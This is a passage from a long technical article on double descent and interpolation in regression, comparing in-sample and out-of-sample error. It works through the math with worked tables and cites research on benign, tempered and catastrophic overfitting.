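The formula completes the earlier calculation for 100 training examples and 50 relevant features, where the signal strength is 1 and σ² is 0.25.

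| Features p | In-sample error | Squared bias at new inputs | Variance at new inputs | Out-of-sample error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.669 | 0.084 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.255 | 0.505 |
| 75 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.781 | 1.03 |
| 90 | 0.475 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| 99 to 101 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.01 | infinite | infinite |
| 110 | 0.5 | 0.091 | 2.778 | 3.12 |
| 150 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.510 | 1.09 |
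| 202 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.248 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.084 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.028 | 1.18 |

Error at new inputs and error at the training inputs are both lowest at 50 features, and they differ only moderately up to that point. At p = 25 the gap is 0.32, nearly all of it excess bias. The 25 missing features distort the fitted coefficients, which raises error more at new inputs than at the training inputs. From p = 50 to the threshold, the model is correctly specified, so the whole gap is excess variance.

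A model that ignores its inputs and always predicts zero has an error of 1.25. Least squares has a higher error at every p from 80 to 134. After the peak, its error falls to a minimum of about 1.00 near p = 202, then rises back towards 1.25 as the bias grows.

The second minimum is almost twice as high as the first, and a model with 50 features predicts far better than the large models do. Someone who saw only the curve past p = 100 might still conclude that large models suit this problem, because error falls by two thirds between 110 and 202 features. A second descent shows only that error is lower than at the peak, and any finite error is lower than an infinite peak.

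The error at the second minimum depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), r²/σ², which is 4 here. For independent features of equal variance and a model that includes the whole signal, Hastie and colleagues show that the error past the threshold has a minimum at γ = √SNR/(√SNR − 1), which is γ = 2 when the SNR is 4. If the SNR is 1 or less, there is no minimum past the threshold, and the error keeps falling but stays above that of predicting zero. In this setting, the lowest error occurs below the threshold, however strong the signal.

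### When extra features carry signal

In the example, every feature after the fiftieth is irrelevant, so adding features past the threshold brings no new information. If the later features are relevant, a larger model can capture more of the signal, and the largest model may be the best.

Belkin and colleagues show how much this depends on the order of the features. They take 100 features and 40 training examples, with a signal strength of 1 and σ² = 0.04. If a model's p features are chosen at random, its expected error rises from 1.04 with no features to infinity around p = 40, then falls until p = 100, where their formula gives 0.67, the lowest error on the curve. A small random selection leaves out most of the signal, and the omitted part acts as noise.

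They then let the squared coefficients shrink in proportion to 1/j², where j is the feature's rank, and add the most important features first. By the same formula, the error is now lowest at p = 14, at 0.12. After the peak it falls only to about 0.44, near p = 53, and then rises to 0.67 at p = 100. The model with all 100 features is the same in both cases and has the same error, which is the lowest on the earlier curve but more than five times the lowest on this one.

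The authors think the random order is closer to much of machine learning, where features are plentiful and individually too weak to rank in advance. Ordering features by importance is more like scientific work in which researchers have good reasons for the variables they pick. So when error is lowest past the threshold, the reason may be that nobody knew which features to use, and the problem may not need more features than examples.

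Hastie and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a model that captures more of the signal as features are added. They let the omitted share of the signal fall as (1 + γ)⁻ᵃ, where a larger a means a faster fall. If the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) exceeds 1 and a is small enough, the lowest error is past the threshold. A value of a no greater than 1 + 1/SNR is sufficient, and at such values least squares below the threshold never beats predicting zero. Just past the threshold, bias and variance can fall together because new features both add signal and shorten the solution. With features of equal variance, though, the error still rises again once γ is large enough.

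### Features of unequal scale

The minimum-norm solution relies more on large features than on small ones. Suppose again that the only training example has label 2, but its two features are 10 and 1 rather than 1 and 1. The minimum-norm coefficients are 0.198 and 0.0198, so the large feature supplies 1.98 of the prediction and the small one 0.02. A large feature needs only a small coefficient to have a given effect, so using it adds little to the length of the coefficient vector. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes the result as a preference for simpler models that rely mainly on the most informative directions in feature space.

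This helps if the signal lies in the directions of large variance. The unseen directions then contain little of the signal, so the bias from them is smaller than the factor 1 − n/p suggests. If the signal is spread evenly over directions of large and small variance, Hastie and colleagues find much the same behaviour as with features of equal scale.

In their example of the favourable case, a few hidden variables determine the labels. The model is given only p features, each of which measures a mixture of these variables with some error. Each added feature measures the same hidden variables again, and the measurement errors average out. In both the theory and simulations with 20 hidden variables, error at new inputs falls throughout the range past the threshold and is lowest when p is far larger than n, without the final rise seen in the 100-example curve.

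Random features produce the same pattern without hidden variables. *The generalization error of random features regression* (Mei and Montanari, 2020) analyses a two-layer neural network with random first-layer weights, where training changes only the second layer. Each first-layer unit provides one feature, so p can grow without changing the inputs or the true function. In plain linear regression, adding features changes the inputs.

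Mei and Montanari derive the limiting error as the number of features, the number of examples and the input dimension grow in proportion. Past the threshold, the error falls steadily and is lowest for extremely wide networks. The bias also peaks at the threshold, whereas in plain linear regression with all the relevant features only the variance does. The bias diverges even without label noise, because a finite set of random features cannot represent the true function exactly and least squares amplifies the part they miss. The proof adds a small penalty on large coefficients and removes it only after taking the limit of large sizes. They expect, but do not prove, that exact minimum-norm fits behave the same way.

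A recent analysis of Fourier series finds a peak too, but its case for large models is weaker than it looks. Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, consider a function on D evenly spaced points of a circle. Each feature is a wave of one frequency. The training data are noisy values at about n randomly chosen points, and the model uses about p randomly chosen frequencies out of D. All D true coefficients have the same expected squared size, and the total signal is 1. The total noise over all the points is σ², which is therefore the ratio of noise to signal. As D, n and p grow in proportion, the total error approaches

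1 − 2p/D + (1 + σ²) · p(1 − p/D)/(n − p) when p < n,

1 − 2n/D + (1 + σ²) · n(1 − n/D)/(p − n) when p > n.

The error is infinite at p = n, then falls until the model uses every frequency, where it equals 1 − (1 − σ²)n/D. Without noise, this final error is lower than that of any model below the threshold. With enough noise, a smaller model can have lower error. According to the formulas, if the training data cover at most half the points, this happens once σ² exceeds 1, the level at which noise and signal are equal.

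That result arises because Xu and colleagues score the model by the squared distance between the true and fitted coefficients, which for a Fourier series equals the total squared error over all D points, including the training points. Because the true coefficients are all of similar size, the function's values at different points are uncorrelated, so the training labels don't help predict the rest. The model with every frequency reproduces each training label and predicts zero everywhere else. Compared with a model that always predicts zero, it has lower error only at the training points, and only when the noise is weaker than the signal. At the unobserved points, the error past the threshold falls towards that of predicting zero but never below it.

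## Which assumptions does the impossibility argument need?

The proof that in-sample error stays flat past the interpolation threshold assumes that the test inputs are the training inputs and that the model's prediction at each one equals its training label. If either assumption is false, test error can fall again, sometimes after a very small change to the set-up. The numerical examples below are original calculations unless attributed to a source.

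Assumptions about the label distribution affect only the height of the line. The test loss of an interpolating model is the average of L(ỹᵢ, yᵢ), which does not depend on f̂, however the fresh labels are distributed. Under squared loss, the line is at twice the average variance if the noise variance differs between inputs, and at 2σ² + 1 if every true mean rises by 1 between training and testing.

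The old and new noise may even be correlated. For example, a house with a fine view that the data leave out will sell above the average for its area and age both times. With a correlation of ρ, the cross term in the earlier derivation no longer vanishes, and the height becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is still the same for all interpolating models. When ρ exceeds ½, these models all have lower error than the true function f, whose error is still σ², because part of the old noise recurs in the fresh labels.

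### A second dip before the threshold

Below the threshold, where the theorem does not apply, the in-sample error of least squares is σ² plus the squared bias plus σ²p/n, and the useful features need not come first. In an example with n = 100 and σ² = 1, the squared bias is 6 with no features. Features 1 to 10 reduce it by 4 in equal steps, features 11 to 50 leave it unchanged, features 51 to 60 remove the remaining 2, and later features are irrelevant.

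| Features p | Squared bias | Variance | In-sample error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 200 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The test error falls, rises to a small peak at p = 50, and falls again to about half its first minimum. At the peak the model is far from interpolating, with a training error of 2.5. The test error then rises to 2 at the interpolation threshold and stays there, as the theorem requires.

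This peak has little in common with the one at new inputs. The in-sample error can rise only through the variance term, so its rises along the curve total at most σ². The peak's position depends on the order of the features. If the ten late features came directly after the first ten, the error would fall to 1.2 at p = 20 and then climb steadily to 2, with a single minimum.

With ordinary least squares, too, error at new inputs can have an early second dip only if some of the signal arrives late. *Multiple Descent* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) studies a sequence of regressions in which each model includes every feature that affects its labels, so there is no bias below the threshold. It proves that error at new inputs then never falls as features are added up to p = n, whatever the distribution of the inputs, provided that no feature in the training data is a linear combination of the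 others. Past the threshold, choosing the distribution of each new feature can put peaks almost anywhere, because a standard normal feature lowers the error and one drawn from a suitable mixture of three normal distributions raises it. At the training inputs, all of these curves would be the same flat line past the threshold.

The peak in error at new inputs can occur when p < n. Li and Sonthalia (2023) construct two linear examples in *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent*. In one, the inputs are noisy, the labels depend on a single dominant direction, and the fit is a ridge regression with penalty μ². As the number of examples changes, the error peaks where the ratio of features to examples is 1/(1 + μ²). With 1,000 features and μ = 1, the peak is at 2,000 examples rather than 1,000.

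Their other example has no penalty. A share π₁ of the training inputs points in all directions, and the rest lie along one fixed line. The error at new inputs peaks at p = π₁n, plausibly because the inputs on the line help with only one direction, which leaves π₁n examples to cover all the others. The in-sample variance at that point is σ²p/n = π₁σ², which is only σ²/2 if half the inputs lie on the line.

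### More features than examples, but no exact fit

A model with p > n does not necessarily interpolate. Ridge regression, for example, minimises the sum of squared training errors plus λ times the squared length of the coefficient vector. When λ > 0, it generally does not fit noisy labels exactly, however many features it has.

Its in-sample error is easiest to follow along the perpendicular directions uₖ from the singular value decomposition. Least squares reproduces the labels' component along each direction that the features reach. Ridge regression keeps only a fraction of it,

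aₖ = sₖ² / (sₖ² + λ),

where sₖ is the singular value. Dhillon, Foster and colleagues (2011), in *A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression*, use these fractions to write the fixed-design error term by term. With gₖ for the component of the true means along uₖ, their result becomes

in-sample error = σ² + (1/n) Σₖ [(1 − aₖ)²gₖ² + σ²aₖ²].

The sum runs over n perpendicular directions, and aₖ is zero for any direction that the features do not reach. The first term in the brackets is the bias from shrinking the signal, and the second is the variance.

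Every aₖ is below 1, so the variance cannot exceed σ². A tiny singular value causes the spike at new inputs, but at the training inputs it makes aₖ nearly zero and so removes variance. *Random design analysis of ridge regression* (Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2011) reviews the same fixed-design analysis and bounds the variance by σ²/n times an effective dimension, the sum of the squared fractions aₖ. In a fixed design this sum is the effective number of parameters, pₑ, from the earlier discussion of linear smoothers.

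The variance can't grow without bound, but the error can still change. Let n = 100, λ = 1 and σ² = 1, and suppose the true means have a squared component of 4 along each of the 100 directions. The features come in sets of 100. The columns within each set are perpendicular and have length 1, so each complete set adds 1 to every squared singular value of the data matrix.

| Features p | Squared singular value | Fraction kept | Effective parameters | In-sample error |
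|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 25 | 2.25 |
| 300 | 3 | 0.75 | 56 | 1.81 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.8 | 64 | 1.80 |
| no limit | infinite | 1 | 100 | 2 |

Increasing the number of features from 100 to 400 lowers the in-sample error by a fifth, and the entire decrease occurs past p = n. Without the penalty, the error would be 2 at each of these sizes. The error does not peak before this decrease, because it falls in a straight line from 5 to 2.25 over the first 100 features. The complete curve therefore has one minimum, which lies where the theorem would rule out any change in an interpolating model's error.

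Stopping gradient descent early works in much the same way. Christensen (2024), in a paper also titled *Double Descent*, writes it as another form of shrinkage. After t steps of size η, starting from zero, the fraction kept in each direction is 1 − (1 − ηu)ᵗ, where u is the direction's squared singular value divided by n. Directions with large singular values reach a fraction near 1 first. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, prove that early stopping is never worse than ridge regression by more than a constant factor at new inputs.

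In-sample error can therefore dip twice during training. Suppose the ten fastest directions carry the 4 units of signal from the first table, the next forty carry none, the next ten carry the remaining 2 units, and the last forty carry none. If the singular values drop sharply from each group to the next, the error passes close to 7, 3.1, 3.5 and 1.6 before settling at 2, the only one of these values at which the model interpolates.

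Curth and colleagues show experimentally that a second descent at new inputs does not need an exact fit to the training data either. They fit regressions on a fixed number k of principal components, the directions in which the training inputs vary most, while adding raw features from which to build those components. At the training inputs, the variance of such a model is σ²k/n, no matter how many raw features it has. Extra features can still change the bias, so the in-sample error can also fall beyond p = n.

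All this might suggest that the theorem says little about neural networks, whose training usually stops at a small but nonzero error. In fact it degrades gently. Write δ² for the expected training error under squared loss, and suppose that δ is smaller than σ. The labels lie at a root-mean-square distance of σ from the true means and δ from the predictions, so the predictions lie between σ − δ and σ + δ from the true means. The in-sample error must then lie between

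σ² + (σ − δ)² and σ² + (σ + δ)².

If the training error is 1% of the noise variance, the in-sample error lies between 1.81σ² and 2.21σ². At 0.01%, it lies between 1.98σ² and 2.02σ². Models that nearly interpolate can therefore differ slightly in in-sample error, but not enough to produce a large second descent.

### Several labels at one input

When the same input appears with different labels, as with two houses of equal area and age, no function of the inputs can reproduce every label, so exact interpolation is impossible. Curth notes that repeated inputs also arise when the records are coarser than the characteristics that determine the outcome. If a study records a continuous measurement only as high or low, people with different measurements can have the same input.

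Suppose there are r labels at each of m distinct inputs, so n = rm. Under squared loss, the best possible fit to the training data predicts the average of the r labels at each input. The noise in that average has variance σ²/r, so any model that achieves the best fit has an in-sample error of

σ²(1 + 1/r).

The in-sample error of least squares reaches σ²(1 + m/n) at p = m, where m is the number of distinct inputs and n is the number of labels, and adding more features does not change it. With 100 labels at 50 inputs, the in-sample error stays at 1.5σ² from p = 50 on, while the training error levels off at 0.5σ² and never reaches zero. With ten labels at each of ten inputs, the in-sample error stays at 1.1σ² from p = 10 on. The formula also holds when some inputs have more labels than others, provided that the test repeats each input as often as the training data did.

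If we keep collecting new labels at the same m inputs, the test error exceeds σ² by σ²m/n, which shrinks towards zero as the number of examples n grows. The excess stays at σ² when every example has a new input.

Christensen's simplest example of a model with more coefficients than the data can determine is the one-way analysis of variance. The labels fall into groups, and the model has one overall constant plus one effect for each group. It therefore has one more coefficient than there are groups, so infinitely many coefficient vectors fit equally well. Christensen lists four that correspond to common conventions in statistical software, along with the minimum-norm solution. All of them predict the group averages, so the choice among best fits doesn't affect predictions at the original inputs, although it shapes the second descent at new inputs.

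The proof requires that minimising the training loss determines the prediction at every training input. Squared loss guarantees this even when inputs repeat, but absolute loss does not. Suppose an input appears twice, with labels −1 and 1, and its labels have a true mean of 0 and standard normal noise. Any prediction from −1 to 1 gives the same total absolute error on the two training labels. On a fresh label, however, the expected absolute error is 0.80 for a prediction of 0 and 1.17 for a prediction of 1. Two models can therefore both reach the lowest training loss and have different in-sample errors.

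### Losses that reach zero only at infinity

Curth and colleagues define interpolation as equality between real-valued predictions and labels. A neural network classifier does not usually fit that definition. It outputs a score, and a common way to train it is to minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. If the margin m is the log-odds in favour of the training label, the loss on that example is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is positive for every finite margin, so the loss can always go lower however long training continues.

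Suppose there are two classes and each label is independently flipped with probability 0.2. A model classifies every training example as labelled, with the same margin m throughout. As in the earlier two-class example, the in-sample error rate is the chance that the old and fresh labels disagree, here 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The in-sample cross-entropy is

ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + 0.32m.

The log loss is 0.77 at a margin of 2 and 1.61 at a margin of 5. Its lowest value is 0.63, at a margin of about 0.75, where the model assigns each training label a probability of 0.68. A model that assigns both classes equal probability has a loss of 0.69, which is lower than the loss at a margin of 2.

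The theorem applies to the error rate here, because that loss depends only on the predicted class, but it does not apply to cross-entropy. If larger networks finish training with smaller margins on the noisy examples, in-sample cross-entropy can fall as size increases, even after the networks fit every training label. Longer training raises this loss if it keeps increasing the margins, eventually by about 0.32 for each extra unit of margin.

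### Chosen training inputs, different test inputs

Rosset and Tibshirani separate two assumptions, and the proof uses only the one about the test inputs. Nothing is random in Trefethen's polynomial example, yet the maximum error over the whole interval peaks at degree 50 and then falls.

The mean squared error of the same polynomials at the 51 sample points never rises as the degree increases to 50. Without noise the variance is zero, so this in-sample error is all bias, which raising the degree can't increase. The error is zero at degree 50 and, for exact fits, at every higher degree. Trefethen attributes the rise in the other curve to the Runge phenomenon, known since 1901, in which high-degree polynomials tend to oscillate between evenly spaced points. He stresses that rounding errors do not contribute to it.

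Past degree 50, Trefethen's software selects one of the exact fits by discarding numerically negligible singular values and computing a minimum-norm solution from the rest. The huge oscillations disappear, but the error does not tend to zero as the degree grows. He gets a closer fit by penalising the higher degrees. In exact arithmetic, all interpolating polynomials have the same score at the sample points.

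Christensen gives an example with seven inputs in three clusters: 0, 0.5 and 1; 10; and 19, 19.5 and 20. He warns that anything beyond a parabola is overfitting and can give wild predictions between the clusters. To quantify this, suppose the labels have noise of variance σ². A polynomial of degree 6 passes through all seven labels, so its predictions have variance σ² at each training input, but about 600σ² at the input 5. The parabola's predictions have an average variance of 0.43σ² at the training inputs and a variance of 0.56σ² at 5. In a test at the training inputs, the four extra coefficients therefore add only about half a σ² to the average variance, while at 5 they add about a thousand times as much. Christensen points out that this danger can be seen in advance, because the variance of a prediction, relative to σ², depends only on the inputs.

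Engineers face a similar problem when they reconstruct a whole field, such as sea surface temperature, from a few sensors. *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling* (2026) derives the reconstruction error from the structure of the data and the choice of sensors, whereas most theories of double descent assume random sampling. It traces the instability to design decisions in the reconstruction method. Its experiments use 100 basic patterns, up to 200 sensors and 16 combinations of design choices, and the training and test errors are nearly equal. In both cases the task is to recover the entire field, including places without a sensor, so even the training error measures reconstruction at unmeasured locations.

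The phrase "fixed design" can hide this distinction. When Hsu and colleagues say that a fixed-design analysis assesses accuracy only on data already seen, they mean that the test inputs repeat the training inputs. *Experimental Design for Overparameterized Learning* (2020) studies how to choose which inputs to label, and analyses models with more parameters than examples "for a given fixed design". It finds that prediction error is dominated by bias in some cases, by variance in others, and by neither in the rest, where both matter. Interpolating models tested at their own training inputs would always have zero bias and a variance of σ², so these different cases can arise only if the predictions are for other inputs.

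Returning to the same houses or households may not be enough to repeat the inputs, either. Suppose a second survey measures each feature with a small independent error of variance τ², while the true mean labels stay the same. An interpolating linear model no longer predicts exactly the old label. Its expected error becomes

2σ² + τ² E‖β̂‖²,

where ‖β̂‖² is the squared length of the fitted coefficient vector. That length peaks at the threshold and then falls. With the large-sample formula of Hastie and colleagues, a signal strength of 1 and σ² = 0.25, it is about 26 at p/n = 1.01 and 0.75 at p/n = 2. If the measurement error has 1% of a feature's variance, the error on the repeat survey is 0.76 just past the threshold and 0.51 at twice as many features as examples. With exact measurements it would be 0.5 at both.

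## Can a model that fits noisy labels exactly still predict well?

A model that fits noisy labels exactly can sometimes predict well at new inputs. Patil and colleagues note that, as n grows, the error of some interpolating models at new inputs approaches that of the true function f. At its training inputs, such a model cannot predict well, because its in-sample error always exceeds that of f by σ².

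When a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well, most papers call it benign overfitting. Curth objects that "overfitting" already means a close fit that harms prediction, so it cannot be benign. She prefers "benign interpolation", because "interpolation" means an exact fit, whether or not it harms prediction. Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) also use "interpolation" in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, keep the older phrase but avoid the contradiction by defining overfitting as zero training error on a problem where even the best predictor makes errors.

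### Narrow spikes

A model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well at new inputs if it fits the noise only very close to the training inputs. One way to build such a model is to take a good estimate of f that does not interpolate, such as an average over many neighbours, and add a narrow spike at each training input so that the prediction there equals the label. With 1,000 training inputs between 0 and 1 and spikes one millionth wide, the spikes cover a thousandth of the interval, so a new input almost never falls on one. The spikes add at most about 0.001σ² to the test error at new inputs, but about σ² at the training inputs, where every test point falls on a spike.

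Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, tests a rule of this kind called memorize-and-smooth. Each input has one informative feature with eight possible values and 16 irrelevant binary features, which makes 524,288 possible inputs. The informative feature determines the correct class, and the label is wrong with probability 0.2 or 0.1, depending on that feature. The rule returns the stored label if the input occurred in training, and otherwise predicts the majority label among training examples with the same informative feature value. Nikolaou compares it with four standard methods on 4,096 training examples. All five fit about 99.9% of the training labels.

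| Method | Error rate at new inputs, above the minimum of 0.15 |
|---|---|
| Memorize-and-smooth | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.064 |
| One nearest neighbour | 0.125 |
| Decision tree | 0.131 |

At the training inputs, all five methods would have nearly the same excess, 0.10, because the training label and a fresh label at the same input disagree with probability 0.25 on average. Three of the methods therefore do better at new inputs than at training inputs, and two do worse. The small excess of memorize-and-smooth comes almost entirely from the 0.8% of new inputs that match a training input.

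A random forest gets a similar result by averaging many decision trees. *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (2015) plots six trees from a forest next to their majority vote. In a single tree, a wrong label can affect a large region. These regions differ from tree to tree, so the wrong label changes the majority vote only in a small area around the noisy point. The paper calls this "spiked-smooth" behaviour. Curth describes such forests as acting like a one-nearest-neighbour rule at the training inputs and like an average over several neighbours elsewhere.

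Every benign interpolator must behave differently at its training inputs than at new ones. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove this in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*. If training error and excess error at new inputs both tend to zero, the model's root-mean-square distance from f tends to σ at the training inputs and to zero over the whole input distribution. The share of inputs where the model differs from f by more than any fixed amount also tends to zero.

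A function that changes only gently between inputs cannot fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well when the number of input dimensions stays fixed. *Mind the spikes* (2023) proves this for kernel methods, which predict with a weighted sum of similarity functions centred on the training inputs. In this setting, an exact fit that still predicts well, called benign interpolation, is possible if and only if the fitted function has large enough derivatives. The paper achieves benign interpolation by adding a narrow spike to a smooth similarity function.

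Park and colleagues extend the idea to two-layer neural networks of finite width. They choose the starting weights so that most hidden units respond only to inputs in a tiny region. During training, the other units fit the overall function and these local units fit the remaining noise. The excess error vanishes as n grows. This proves that gradient training can find a benign interpolator in a fixed dimension, but only from starting weights designed for the purpose and with inputs spread evenly over a sphere.

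### Benign, tempered and catastrophic cases

In many interpolating models, fitting the noise makes predictions worse but not useless. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies methods by their error at new inputs as n grows without limit. The error of a benign method approaches the lowest possible value, while that of a tempered method approaches a higher but finite value. The error of a catastrophic method grows without bound or, in classification, ends up no better than that of random guessing.

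The join-the-dots predictor from the three-point example is tempered. At a fraction t of the way between two neighbouring inputs, it weights their labels by 1 − t and t, so its variance is σ²((1 − t)² + t²), which averages 2σ²/3 over t. More data removes the bias by moving the neighbours closer together, but each prediction still averages only two labels. Under squared loss, the excess error of the one-nearest-neighbour rule tends to σ², the same as at the training inputs. Polynomial interpolation and least squares at p = n are both catastrophic.

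One old method can produce all three outcomes. It classifies a new input by a vote of all training examples, each weighted by 1/(distance)^β, and returns the stored label at a training input. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, show that the outcome depends on how β compares with the number of input dimensions, d. In an idealised case, with the training inputs spread evenly around the new one, the i-th closest example gets a weight proportional to i^(−β/d). For a million examples, the shares of the total weight are easy to work out:

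| β | Share of the closest example | Share of the closest 1% | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| d/2 | 0.05% | 10% | catastrophic |
| d | 7% | 68% | benign |
| 2d | 61% | nearly 100% | tempered |

When β is above d, a few neighbours determine the prediction, so one wrong label among them can change it. When β is below d, distant examples can outweigh near ones. The proof of this case puts a small cluster of one class inside a large ring of the other, and the rule misclassifies the cluster even if very few labels are wrong. Barzilai and colleagues call an error catastrophic if it stays above a constant however low the noise, which doesn't require it to be as high as random guessing. At β = d, the closest example's share of the total weight falls towards zero as n grows, while the share of any small neighbourhood rises towards one, both at a slow, logarithmic rate.

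Mallinar and colleagues find that deep networks trained to interpolate are tempered. They trained image classifiers to tell animals from vehicles, with some of the training labels flipped. As the number of examples increased, the test error settled at a level that rose with the share of flipped labels. A smaller network stopped after one epoch showed benign behaviour, but it did not interpolate. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) cites a 2023 proof about two-layer networks trained on n examples, where the true label never varies and some training labels are flipped. The proof shows that interpolation is benign if the input dimension exceeds roughly n² log n, but only tempered in one dimension.

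Training error cannot distinguish the three cases, but unlabelled new inputs can help. Nikolaou trains each candidate model on two halves of the data separately and measures how much its predictions at new inputs depend on which half it was trained on. On 15 real datasets with label noise, choosing the candidate with the least dependence lost 60% less accuracy, relative to the best candidate, than choosing by ordinary validation on held-out labels. The method can fail when candidates underfit, because both trained copies may make the same wrong predictions.

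### Many weak directions and a few strong ones

In linear regression, features of small variance can act like the spikes. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, ten strong features of variance 1 that carry the whole signal, and 100,000 irrelevant features of variance 0.0001, all independent. The squares of one input's weak features sum to about 10, while the products of corresponding weak features from two different inputs typically sum to about 0.03, positive or negative. A combination of weak features can therefore change the prediction at one training input by the full size of its noise and barely affect the predictions at the others.

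The minimum-norm solution fits the signal mostly with the strong features and the remaining noise with the weak ones. At a new input, each of the 1,000 fitted noise terms contributes about 0.3% of its size with a random sign, for a total variance of 0.01σ². Estimating the ten strong coefficients adds another 0.01σ². The excess error from noise is therefore about 0.02σ² at new inputs, compared with σ² at the training inputs.

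This depends on both the number of weak features and their size. Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, set out a standard approximation for the error. Let λᵢ be the variance along the i-th of the perpendicular directions, and let κ be the number that solves Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = n. Then

excess error from noise ≈ σ²A/(n − A), where A = Σᵢ λᵢ²/(λᵢ + κ)².

A companion formula gives the squared bias. Applied to three versions of the example, they give:

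| Weak features | Variance of each | Excess error from noise | Squared bias, as a share of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.02σ² | 0.01% |
| 2,000 | 0.005 | 1.0σ² | 0.005% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.01σ² | 99% |

The second version has the same total weak variance as the first but too few directions to spread the noise over, and its excess at new inputs is as large as at the training inputs. In the third version, the extra features are no longer weak. They make the noise harmless but also absorb nearly all the signal, as in the earlier formulas for features of equal variance.

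Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, prove the general conditions. With the variances in descending order, they define two effective ranks for the directions after the k-th:

rₖ = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)/λₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)²/Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

Both equal the number of remaining directions if these have equal variance, and are smaller if a few of them dominate. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a certain constant times n. Up to constant factors, the excess error from noise is

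σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The first term is the error from estimating the strong directions, and the second is the error from using the weak ones to fit noise. In the first version of the example, k* is 10 and R_{k*} is 100,000, which gives 0.02σ² again. The bias also vanishes if the total variance divided by the largest λᵢ is small compared with n, a condition the third version does not meet.

These conditions are hard to meet when the feature distribution stays the same as n grows. Bartlett and colleagues show that with infinitely many features and variances λₖ = 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)), interpolation is benign only when α = 1 and β > 1, where the variances fall just fast enough to have a finite sum. For a plain power law with α > 1, Mallinar and colleagues find that the excess from noise tends to (α − 1)σ², so the method is tempered. This excess is below the in-sample value of σ² when α < 2 and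 above it when α > 2.

Benign interpolation is possible for many more distributions if the number of features p grows faster than the number of examples n. Growth at the same rate is not enough. Muthukumar and colleagues prove, for a broad class of features, that any linear interpolator has excess error at least of order σ²n/p. This holds even for an ideal interpolator built with knowledge of the true coefficients, because it must also fit the noise. A model with twice as many features as examples at every n can therefore be tempered at best.

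The result is sensitive to the weak directions. In recent work, Imanov and colleagues construct a benign problem and change its feature variances by an amount that becomes negligible by the usual measures of matrix size. The excess from noise then tends to about 0.17σ² instead of vanishing. By contrast, changing k directions by any amount moves A/n by at most 3k/n. The variances near κ matter most, so a good estimate of the few largest ones is little help in predicting whether interpolation will be harmless.

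*Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) studies features with higher variance in one direction and equal variance in all the others. In this setting, whether interpolation is benign, tempered or catastrophic depends on how large the higher variance is and how closely the true coefficients align with that direction.

Barzilai and Shamir study fits that minimise a different measure of coefficient size, since some common training algorithms, such as Adam, do not favour the smallest Euclidean length. If the measure is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values raised to a power above 1, interpolation can still be benign under similar conditions. If it is the plain sum of absolute values, interpolation may not be benign. In their counterexample, each feature takes one of two opposite values, and the excess error grows at least in proportion to σ² log n. Muthukumar and colleagues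 had earlier attributed the weakness of such fits to their using few features, which concentrates the noise instead of spreading it out.

### Bias at new inputs

Noise is not the only source of error for an interpolating model. Its bias is zero at the training inputs but generally not at new ones. Curth demonstrates the difference with the k-nearest-neighbour simulations mentioned earlier, where a smaller k means a more complex model. The true function, adapted from one by the statistician Jerome Friedman, has five features drawn uniformly between 0 and 1:

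f(x) = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − ½)² + 10x₄ + x₅.

The experiment uses 100 training examples, 100 test examples and noise with a standard deviation of σ = 5. At the training inputs, bias falls steadily and variance rises as k, the number of neighbours, decreases, which is the textbook trade-off. At new inputs, the variance is the same but the bias is U-shaped in k. Increasing k from 1 to 10 reduces both bias and variance, so there is no trade-off in that range. The textbook pattern can therefore fail for a simple method with five features, even without overparameterisation.

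To explain the U shape, Curth splits the bias at a new input x₀ into two parts. The neighbour-matching bias is f(x₀) − f(x̄), where x̄ is the average position of the k nearest neighbours of x₀. It arises because the neighbours are not centred on x₀. The averaging bias is f(x̄) minus the average of f over the neighbours. It arises because f is curved, and it is zero if f is linear or k = 1.

For a one-dimensional example, let f(x) = x², with training inputs 1, 2 and 4 and a new input at 1.4, where the true value is 1.96.

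| k | Neighbour-matching bias at 1.4 | Averaging bias at 1.4 | Total bias at 1.4 | Total bias at training input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.29 | −0.25 | −0.54 | −1.5 |
| 3 | −3.48 | −1.56 | −5.04 | −6 |

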